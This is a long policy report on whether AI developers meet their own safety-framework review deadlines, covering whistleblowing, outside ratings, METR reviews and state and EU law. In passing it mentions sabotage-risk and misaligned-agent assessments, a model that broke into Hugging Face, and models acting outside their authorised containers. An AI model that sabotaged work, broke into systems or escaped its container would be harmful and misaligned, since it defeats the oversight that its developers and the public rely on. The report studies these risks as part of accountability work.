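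Anthropic had already loosened one part of that goal in July, in what it called a clarification. It had planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text. If staff revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 July, the deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. The new rule allows a longer wait, but it makes sense because the public mainly needs to know which text shaped the models in use.

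The log can also be out of date. Anthropic first reported on two September deadlines and the October one on 19 October, after all three had passed. It has no deadline for updating the log, and for almost three weeks readers could not tell whether it had met those goals. A one-line entry on each target date would solve this.

In his thezvi post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic would largely agree about the Roadmap, which it never presented as binding. The person who led the rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that the older policy bound the company to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Calling the new goals non-binding from the start at least avoids giving that impression again.

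### How a lapse reaches the public

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The choice matters because the officer also interprets the policy and might have approved the decision an employee wants to challenge. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

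Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any problem it confirms and document its findings. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will promptly tell the board and "may" tell the public.

Suppose staff file twelve reports in a year, Anthropic confirms three, and one of those involves a material risk. The board would hear about all twelve. Anthropic might choose to publicly announce the one involving a material risk, and some of the others could appear in a Risk Report as departures from its safeguards.

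In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy with more channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help with cases like two of the four shortfalls in 2024, which were partly due to ambiguous wording.

AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, welcomed the first public version of Anthropic's in December 2025 (*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish one, after OpenAI in October 2024. When Anthropic published its policy, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published either nothing or only fragments.

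AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often staff suffer retaliation. Anthropic had informally shared some information about use of its system in a review with METR, but it had not committed to regular figures. A year with no reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the system, so the share of anonymous reports and surveys of people who used the system would also help.

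Anthropic's yearly procedural compliance review could provide more independent evidence. The company first promised the review in October 2024, so it should have commissioned about two by now. No results appear to be public. Anthropic never promised to publish them, so this is not a breach, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews were clean, critical or never done.

METR's published reviews assess the substance of Anthropic's arguments, so they are not a substitute for a published compliance review. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts for that work and METR still published its opinion, so confidentiality is a weak reason to keep a whole compliance review private. A list of deadlines marked "met" or "missed" would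 probably reveal fewer secrets than an analysis of how a model might sabotage the company.

### What the other developers have said

In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, published before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI listed its progress and admitted no missed steps. It promised to publish a revised Preparedness Framework later that year, and did so in April.

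In the update, OpenAI listed the GPT-4o system card, dated August 2024, among the cards it had published, without mentioning that customers had been using the model since May. The entry was accurate, but a reader would need to know the release date to notice the delay.

OpenAI was more open about deep research. It released the product before publishing a system card, but it said it would publish the card before expanding access, and did. OpenAI had therefore announced the delay and did not miss a deadline, which was better than leaving people to discover the delay themselves.

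OpenAI has since admitted errors of judgment, including underestimating the model that broke into Hugging Face. Those admissions concern its safeguards and do not show whether it reviewed its framework on time.

It is less clear whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI has published a list of its own lapses comparable to Anthropic's. Meta and Microsoft would have less to report about missed review schedules, because neither promised to publish an update to its framework by any date.

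Anthropic is not always forthcoming either. Its *Transparency Hub*, a web page updated in July 2026, describes how the company is meeting its voluntary commitments and lists no shortfalls. Anthropic writes there that it evaluates its models "at defined intervals", although its main safety policy no longer defines any. It may be referring to its separate legal compliance framework. It also describes its Risk Reports as subject to independent external review, which the policy requires only in certain cases.

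The same company produced a list of lapses in 2024 and a list of good practices in 2026, probably because the tasks differed. Staff who have to explain how the company meets its commitments will describe its programmes, while staff who have to find where it fell short will look for failures. Other developers could easily copy the search for failures.

### When candour looks like failure

The number of lapses a company admits depends on how many it has, how many it finds and how many it publishes. Suppose one company has four lapses in a year, finds three and publishes all three, while another has twelve, finds three and publishes none. A count of admitted lapses would make the first company look worse, although it had a third as many.

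Precise promises further distort the count of admitted failures, since Anthropic could be three days late only because it had set a three-month limit. If journalists and regulators punish every admission, companies will look less hard for failures.

Admissions don't prove good conduct either. A company can gain credibility by admitting small lapses while keeping quiet about large ones, and in 2024 Anthropic considered all four of its shortfalls minor. Its August 2026 disclosure about the contractors' missing bioweapon filters is stronger evidence of candour because it was embarrassing.

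One way to test a company's candour is to look for lapses it has not listed. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* alleges one. In April 2026, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of risks when it released a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. It published one for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, but the post cites evidence that launch partners had access well before then.

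The allegation depends on whether giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it. Anthropic used the word "released" for this step in its risk update, which supports the critics. But Anthropic could argue that the rule was meant for wider launches, since a small group of partners poses less risk than the general public.

On 26 May Anthropic changed its rules on such updates. The requirement now applies to models it deploys publicly, so early access for partners would probably not trigger it. In the changelog, Anthropic called the change a refinement and did not mention a breach. If the critics are right, the company had missed a deadline and left outsiders to discover it.

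## What outside reviewers and scorecards found

Outside groups have graded most of the published safety frameworks, but few have checked whether companies review them on time. Google DeepMind has the best record of updating its framework on schedule, yet it scored 11% for governance in the most detailed ratings, the third-lowest of twelve companies. The raters scored the wording of the framework, so a company can update on time and still score poorly if it commits to very little else.

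Some reviewers read only the frameworks. Others look at what companies have done in public, and a few get access to nonpublic material.

### Ratings of the text

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale for each criterion ran from 0%, for not mentioning the practice, to 100%, for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

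Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their practices. What AI companies already do may be a better comparison. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 51% overall and 75% on governance. The median governance score was 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting provisions that others already have.

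Stelling and colleagues divide governance, where one would expect a review schedule to earn credit, into decision-making, internal challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. They have no separate heading for how often a company reviews its framework. Anthropic got the highest governance score, 49%, for version 2.2 of its policy, although that version set no interval for reviewing the policy.

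The audit scores matter for review schedules because an internal auditor is one of the few people likely to notice that a review never took place. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position.

Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a changelog that gives reasons. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

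The raters acknowledge that their ratings cover whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good or whether the company follows it. They also acknowledge that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. A company advised by the people who set the criteria would naturally do well on them even without favouritism, so G42's rank is weaker evidence than the other companies' ranks.

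The age of the ratings is a bigger problem, because Anthropic has published five versions of its policy since the one Stelling and colleagues rated. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so the 34% is best read as a score for the 2025 policy.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly, using 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gather the evidence, and a panel of seven experts awards letter grades. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Each expert grades only some of the areas and decides how much each indicator matters. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

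This lets the experts use evidence that a checklist would miss, but makes it harder to see why a company got a particular grade. The panel's published explanations are mostly short comments, while SaferAI's researchers published a score, a quotation and a reason for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion.

Five companies appear in both assessments. The percentages are SaferAI's, for the text of the frameworks, and the letters are the panel's.

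| Company | Text, overall | Text, governance | Panel, safety frameworks | Panel, governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F |

The two governance columns measure different things. The panel's governance grade covers company structure and whistleblowing, while provisions on oversight and audit count towards its safety frameworks grade. The assessments are also less independent than they look, because the Future of Life Institute draws on SaferAI's evidence and uses its indicators for safety frameworks. The panel does its own grading, but if SaferAI's indicators leave something out, the panel may well miss it too.

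The panel rewards promises as well as actions. It credited Anthropic's framework for committing to third-party compliance reviews and outside review of its Risk Reports. In the index's separate assessment of how companies test their models, reviewers criticised Anthropic for having "no independent audit". Both comments are fair, because Anthropic has promised the compliance review but no results are public. Someone who read only the framework grade would think better of the company's oversight than the evidence supports.

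Giving credit for promises can also produce odd results among the lowest scorers. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, but each got a D- in that area, partly for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got a D.

Small changes in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, but its average of 2.28 is only 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute still calls it a C+ elsewhere in the same document. The experts' comments on changes to the frameworks' text are more informative. They said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, which became the main finding in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anyone who only counted new versions would have taken those revisions as signs of diligence.

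For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its panel an evidence sheet that listed some review promises beside the relevant parts of the EU Code of Practice. The promises included Google DeepMind's commitment to update its framework at least once a year and xAI's intention to publish both updates to its framework and information on how well xAI was following it. The sheet did not record whether the companies had met their dates.

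The evidence sheet also shows how hard it is to keep track of versions. It lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework, dated 14 July 2025. METR's list of frameworks gives no update for Meta, so anyone relying on that list would wrongly conclude that Meta had not updated its first version. The sheet takes the names of Google DeepMind's internal oversight councils from version 2.0 of the company's framework, which had been replaced in September. The entry is labelled correctly, but an expert reading quickly could easily credit the company for wording no longer in force.

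### Where the raters disagree

Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which covered a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's panel also rated Google DeepMind above Meta.

The difference comes mostly from what raters count. Meta's framework describes specific ways its models might contribute to a catastrophe and commits to more detailed monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, but the company does better once raters include its research and the reports it publishes on its models. I expect a rating based only on whether developers met the dates they set would also favour Google DeepMind, since Meta set none.

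OpenAI's ranking also depends on the method. It was one point behind Anthropic in SaferAI's ratings and clearly behind in the panel's, but it came first in the main study of how well companies kept their promises to the White House.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration secured from 2023 onwards:

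- testing models by attacking them, inside and outside the company;
- sharing information about risks;
- protecting model weights;
- encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
- marking AI-generated content;
- reporting publicly on capabilities and safety;
- researching risks to society;
- using AI to address major social problems.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the original text. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%.

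The study came out in August 2025, but it covers evidence only through the end of 2024. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence, while OpenAI had seventeen. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories. For example, a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

Public evidence is a particularly poor guide to security. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average across all sixteen was 17%. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get the same zero as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. They still argue that companies making such prominent promises should be willing to show how they keep them, and that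 most could reveal more without giving up secrets.

I find this mostly persuasive, but it means the study measures disclosure at least as much as conduct. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. They may have done more than the others, but they are also large developers that publish a lot. SaferAI's researchers rated only frameworks, partly because counting every document would favour companies that publish more.

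The study is of little use for judging punctuality. Its indicators for public reporting cover whether a company reported such things as its models' limitations and safety test results, but not when. A system card published 87 days after launch, as GPT-4o's was, would presumably earn the same points as one published on launch day.

Wang and colleagues suggested that under future agreements, companies might publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they had done about each part of it. The first seven signatories made their promises in July 2023, so under that rule their reports would have been due in January 2024. A missing report would have been obvious, and researchers wouldn't have had to search hundreds of documents to find out what the companies had done.

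No later study appears to have repeated the scoring with newer evidence. The closest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published about twice a year. Reviewers for the December 2025 edition stressed the persistent gap between published frameworks and what companies did. But the index also relies heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute says it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

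### Watchdogs and trackers

Watchdogs have been better at catching missed dates because they start with a specific promise and check whether it was kept. The Midas Project noticed xAI's missed deadline within days.

The Midas Project had already examined the Seoul commitments when they fell due. In a press release of 19 February 2025, it announced that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promise (The Midas Project, 2025). METR counts Meta and xAI among the companies with published frameworks, but its list only shows whether a framework exists. The Midas Project also judged whether the framework contained what the company had promised.

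The Midas Project also tracks changes to AI companies' policies. A company can edit a web page without announcing it, and later readers will see only the new wording. With dated copies, a reader can check whether a promise changed from "will update" to "will review", and whether this happened before or after the deadline.

Software can do much of this work. Open Terms Archive, which records changes to the terms of online services, has followed generative AI providers in the European Union since November 2025, checking 56 documents from twelve services twice a day. It focuses on the rules for using AI products rather than on safety frameworks, but the same method could date a new framework's publication to within about twelve hours. There are only around a dozen frameworks to follow, so the cost would be small.

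Someone still has to read the changes, and that is harder to sustain. Outsiders' trackers go out of date just as companies' frameworks do, and they often have less funding. AI Lab Watch and a companion site on companies' safety claims are both one-person projects by Zach Stein-Perlman. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed both as last updated in September 2025. He never promised to keep them current, and the old analyses are still useful.

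### METR's access to private evidence

METR has seen evidence that other reviewers can't get. Anthropic gave it supplementary material on 6 March, ten days after publishing the February 2026 Risk Report. METR examined one section of the report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

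The private material included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions in a staff survey. METR could also draw on an earlier review of Anthropic's work, for which it had received redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The survey mattered because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they were no longer very informative. Anthropic instead asked sixteen staff members whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The company reported that none thought the model met the threshold.

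METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with that evidence. The lowest probability staff could choose in the survey was "<50%", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. That makes the answers a weak basis for calling a risk very low. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out.

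Five of the sixteen at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it warned that following up only with people who gave alarming answers could bias the results. It also found that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short; Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

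Besides objecting to the survey, METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not do the whole job would not rule out such a speedup.

METR agreed with the report's claim but concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that customers had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a key field of research. Some of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic published the report in February.

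METR issued two versions of the review. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the report to make clear that one person never answered the question, so it withdraws one significant criticism and one minor one. Its main conclusion is the same in both. METR recommends the original, which is sensible because the updated version covers a text that Anthropic had not yet published. METR (2026) had also issued two versions of its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

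The arrangement let Anthropic request redactions and veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR was free throughout to tell people that a review was under way, so they could have noticed if it never appeared. METR hopes that in future the company will be able to request redactions but not block publication. Until then, a published review is good evidence about the report it covers, but the harshest reviews might go unpublished.

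Which sections a reviewer covers matters at least as much. METR said it had not reviewed the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later raised one of the ratings in those sections, after discovering that its filters had been off for contractors. METR might have missed the problem too, as Anthropic's own staff had. But it would be misleading to say simply that METR reviewed the February report.

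The August report also received a partial outside review, in which METR assessed the section on misalignment. No outside review of the other sections appears to be public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one when The Next Web covered the report in August.

METR has also assessed risk without starting from a company's own report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. All four companies took part, and METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Because the assessment covers a fixed period, it can include models that a company doesn't plan to release. It was a pilot and has no schedule yet, but repeating it every year would give the public a regular check that didn't depend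 on the companies' own review dates.

### Who would notice a missed review?

| Method | Does it check for a review schedule? | Does it check whether the company kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of framework text | Not under a separate heading | No |
| Expert panel | Sees some review promises among its evidence | Not systematically |
| Study of White House commitments | No | No; it checks other promises, without dates |
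| Watchdogs and version trackers | Yes, if they record the promise | Yes, when the company promised to publish something |
| METR's reviews of Risk Reports | No | No; they examine the argument |
| Compliance review commissioned by the company | It should | It should, but Anthropic has published no results |

METR compared twelve frameworks and found language about updates in all of them. Like the ratings of text, this comparison covers only the frameworks' wording, so it doesn't show which developers followed through.

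The Future of Life Institute may be in the best position to find out whether companies review their frameworks on schedule. It already surveys companies about practices that they don't otherwise disclose, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the latest survey. It could ask each company when it last reviewed its framework, who carried out the review and whether anything changed. The institute would have to take the answers on trust, but a company that had missed its annual review would have to admit it, leave the question blank or answer falsely.

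## Who can enforce a review date

By mid-November 2026, no regulator or court appeared to have acted against a frontier developer over a late review. Enforcing most review dates falls to the company's own executives and directors, who can also change the dates. Since January, California has been able to seek fines from the largest developers for certain breaches of its AI safety law, SB 53. A missed yearly review is not on the list, but the state could probably still seek a fine if the company had promised the review in the framework it published to comply with the law.

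### Executives

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two executives give final approval to each Risk Report, so the people responsible for the reports can propose later deadlines for them. The officer also interprets the policy, and therefore any unclear deadline in it.

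These executives are well placed to get a report out on time. Anthropic makes the officer responsible for giving the work enough resources. But its policy sets no penalty for lateness, such as a pause on model releases while a Risk Report is overdue.

A ban on new releases during that time would give executives a strong reason to finish the report, but it might tempt them to rush out a weak one so that a launch could go ahead. A milder rule would let a longer interval take effect only after the next report is published. Anthropic could still adjust its schedule, but not to extend the deadline for a report that was already running late.

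Executives have openly changed timing rules before. There were respectable reasons for the longer testing interval of 2024 and the coverage date of July 2026, but both changes also made things easier for the people who proposed them.

### Boards and trustees

Anthropic's board can refuse to extend a deadline or order management to finish an overdue report. As a last resort, it can replace the chief executive. It also receives quarterly updates on suspected breaches, so it should hear about a missed deadline if an employee reports one.

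The Trust has less power over deadlines than the board. Since the first version of its policy in 2023, Anthropic has had to consult the Trust about changes, but it does not need the Trust's consent. Trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but this is little help when the report has not been written. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for outside reviewers and for some reports, but not for the reports' dates.

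The trustees' strongest power is over the board. Anthropic explains on its transparency page that the Trust can elect directors and, over time, appoint a majority of them. Trustees who thought the board was careless about deadlines could choose stricter directors. That might improve the company's habits over several years, but it would be a drastic and slow response to a report three weeks late.

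There is no public record of the board or the Trust blocking a change to a deadline or responding to a missed one. This is only weak evidence that they never have, because boards rarely publicise such disagreements.

OpenAI's leadership can change the Preparedness Framework without the board's prior approval, though the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's arrangement protects a deadline better, because its board has to approve a new one before it takes effect.

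The power to reverse decisions is also of little use when a review is missed. The board could restore the old text if OpenAI's leadership weakened the framework, but if nobody held the annual review, there would be no decision to reverse, and the directors would have to notice the omission themselves. The committee that sees material changes to OpenAI's newer compliance framework has the same problem, because a skipped review produces no changes for it to see. A standing item on the board's agenda every April would solve this for the Preparedness Framework.

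Google DeepMind leaves reviews of its framework to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An employee who thought the annual review was late could not tell from the framework which committee to ask.

### Outsiders without legal powers

The firm that carries out Anthropic's procedural compliance review is the outsider most likely to catch a missed date. But Anthropic commissions the review, and the policy does not say what happens if the findings are bad. If the reviewer reported that a Risk Report was two months late, the policy would not require Anthropic to act or to tell the public.

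METR and other expert reviewers can criticise a report or decline to endorse it. Watchdogs can embarrass a company, as the Midas Project did when xAI missed its deadline in May 2025. After TechCrunch covered the lapse, xAI still took 99 days to publish the overdue framework.

Embarrassment enforces a promise best when the promise is clear and people care about it. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's old pledge to pause had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation, and that admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would not provoke the same reaction. Publishing a Risk Report late would presumably provoke even less. They write that Anthropic is currently in effect "grading its own homework", and suggest that it could commit to working with independent review organisations, which would give people a reason to set them up.

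Individual politicians can demand answers by a certain date, but they may have no way to enforce the deadline. On 10 August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent Anthropic questions about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) said the reply was insufficient and did not fully answer most of his questions. One of them was how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container.

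Casar set a new deadline of 15 September and asked whether, and by what date, Anthropic would publish a report on the incidents as detailed as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. He did not threaten a penalty. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas, but a single member writing a letter can only make a refusal look bad. The letter is evidence of how this kind of pressure works, but it concerned security incidents, so it does not show that anyone in Congress has pressed a developer to meet a review date.

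### What the laws require

| Law | Reviewing the framework | Reports | Maximum penalty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | At least once a year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Public report by a model's launch; summaries of risks from internal use sent to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general |
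| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | At least every 12 months, sooner if there are grounds to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it | Model Report to the AI Office for a new model; updates at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
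| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | At least once a year | Safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state attorney general |

The review duty in California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "large" frontier developers. These are developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text.

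These developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they revisit and update it, including any events that trigger an update. They must also "review and, as appropriate, update" it at least once a year (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law). That wording is close to OpenAI's promise about the Preparedness Framework and has the same weakness, because a review that changes nothing need not leave a public record.

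Developers send their summaries of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The public cannot request the summaries under the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot see which schedule a company chose or whether a summary was late.

From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a report every year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on what employees have disclosed. Both will anonymise and combine the information, so a reader might learn that employees had complained about AI companies, but not that a particular company had skipped its review.

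Legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. For the smallest company that counts as large under the law, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations when a review is late. If each late review is a single violation, the fine would be trivial for any leading developer, and most of the deterrent would come from the lawsuit and the publicity.

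Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and calls the law foundational but limited. That seems about right for review dates, because the law made an industry practice mandatory but gave the public no easy way to see whether companies comply.

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. Signatories promise to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months and to update the Model Reports on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI's three grounds for skipping an update, such as a more capable model arriving within a month, follow exceptions in the Code.

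Missing one of the Code's dates is not in itself an offence, but it would weaken the company's claim to comply with the Act. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. A company that has not signed is not bound by the six-month deadline, but it must show by other means that it manages the most serious risks.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers, which may be its most useful power for review dates. The Future of Life Institute has to take a developer's survey answers on trust, but a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for lying to the Commission.

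New York's requirements for frameworks largely follow California's, with higher penalties for repeat violations. Because both states require the same yearly review, New York's law adds little to what a company has to do, but it means a second attorney general could ask about the review.

Illinois's SB 315 instead provides for audits from 2028. If auditors have to check the timing of reviews, they could ask for minutes, drafts and the names of participants, even if the company had published nothing. That would address the main weakness of the Californian law, although frontier developers' frameworks will probably have changed several times by 2028.

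State laws may not last in their present form. Federal law can override SB 53, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override the states' review dates and set weaker ones or none.

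### When a missed date breaks the law in California

Under SB 53, California can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or compliance, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The law separately requires the developer to review its framework every year, but the penalty clause does not mention that duty.

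A company's own promise can fill this gap. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will assess the document at least every twelve months. The law requires OpenAI to comply with the framework it publishes, so skipping the assessment would be a punishable violation. A company that promised only to revisit its framework "as needed" would still have a legal duty to review it every year, but it would be harder to fine for skipping a review.

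The table applies these rules to Larkfield, the invented company from the start of this report, assuming it is now large enough for the law to cover it.

| What Larkfield does | Could California seek a penalty under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| It promises a yearly review in its legal framework and skips it | Yes, for not following its framework |
| It gives no interval in that framework and does not review it for two years | Doubtful, because it has broken a duty that the penalty clause does not list |
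| It skips the review and announces that it held one | Yes, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable |
| It makes a material change and publishes it 45 days later | Yes, because it had 30 days |
| It changes a promised six-monthly review to a yearly one before the review is due, and publishes its reasons | No |
| It misses a date that appears only in a separate voluntary policy | Probably not |

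Larkfield's legal risk in the second row is greater than it looks. The attorney general could argue that a framework nobody has reviewed for two years is not a "compliant document". SB 53 also leaves other legal remedies in place, so he could rely on California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

The fifth row shows the limits of enforcing a company's own promises. A developer can lawfully relax a strict schedule as long as it explains the change and still reviews the framework once a year. A developer also takes on more legal risk with every precise date it adds. The law may therefore encourage companies to promise only the yearly minimum.

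Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, so a watchdog that found a missed review would have to persuade him to act. SB 53 also protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents if they report to the attorney general that their employer has broken the law and have reasonable cause to believe it. The protection covers reports of any breach of the chapter, including a missed yearly review, whether or not the breach carries a fine.

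The protection is fairly strong. If an employee shows that reporting the problem contributed to their dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can award legal fees to employees who win. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, but the people who would organise a framework review are probably permanent staff.

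This may be the most practical way for California to learn about a missed review. The state receives no notice when a company decides to change nothing, and it can't seek a fine of up to $1 million for a missed review it doesn't know about.

### Two documents, one of them voluntary

Just before SB 53 took effect, in December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with that law and other regulations. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, leaving the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework.

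Because of this division, California probably can't enforce Anthropic's deadline for Risk Reports, which is the easiest of its deadlines to check. If Anthropic published the next report in April 2027 instead of February, anyone could see that it was late, but California would struggle to treat the delay as a breach of the compliance framework unless that document contained the same promise.

The state could argue that the documents' titles do not matter. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its contents: documented procedures for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both fit that description fairly well. The companies could reply that they have published the framework the law requires, and that the law does not make every other safety document binding. Anthropic also points out in its policy that it uses "catastrophic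 risk" in the ordinary sense, whereas California's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

The companies' reading is the more natural one, and there is a reasonable case for letting them keep two documents, one binding and one not. If missing an ambitious goal could lead to a lawsuit, their lawyers would remove such goals. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap might not exist if missing a goal could cost the company $1 million. The drawback is that readers may assume a prominent safety policy is binding when the binding document is a less prominent one they have never read.

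SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in a separate voluntary document. A developer could therefore be penalized for a dishonest Risk Report even if it was published on time, though a late one might go unpunished. California should also receive some of the same information separately, because companies must send it summaries that Williams and Freund consider broadly consistent with the contents of Risk Reports. Officials might therefore know roughly what a late Risk Report will contain before the public does.

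### What enforcers have done so far

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model that OpenAI treated at launch as having High capability in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

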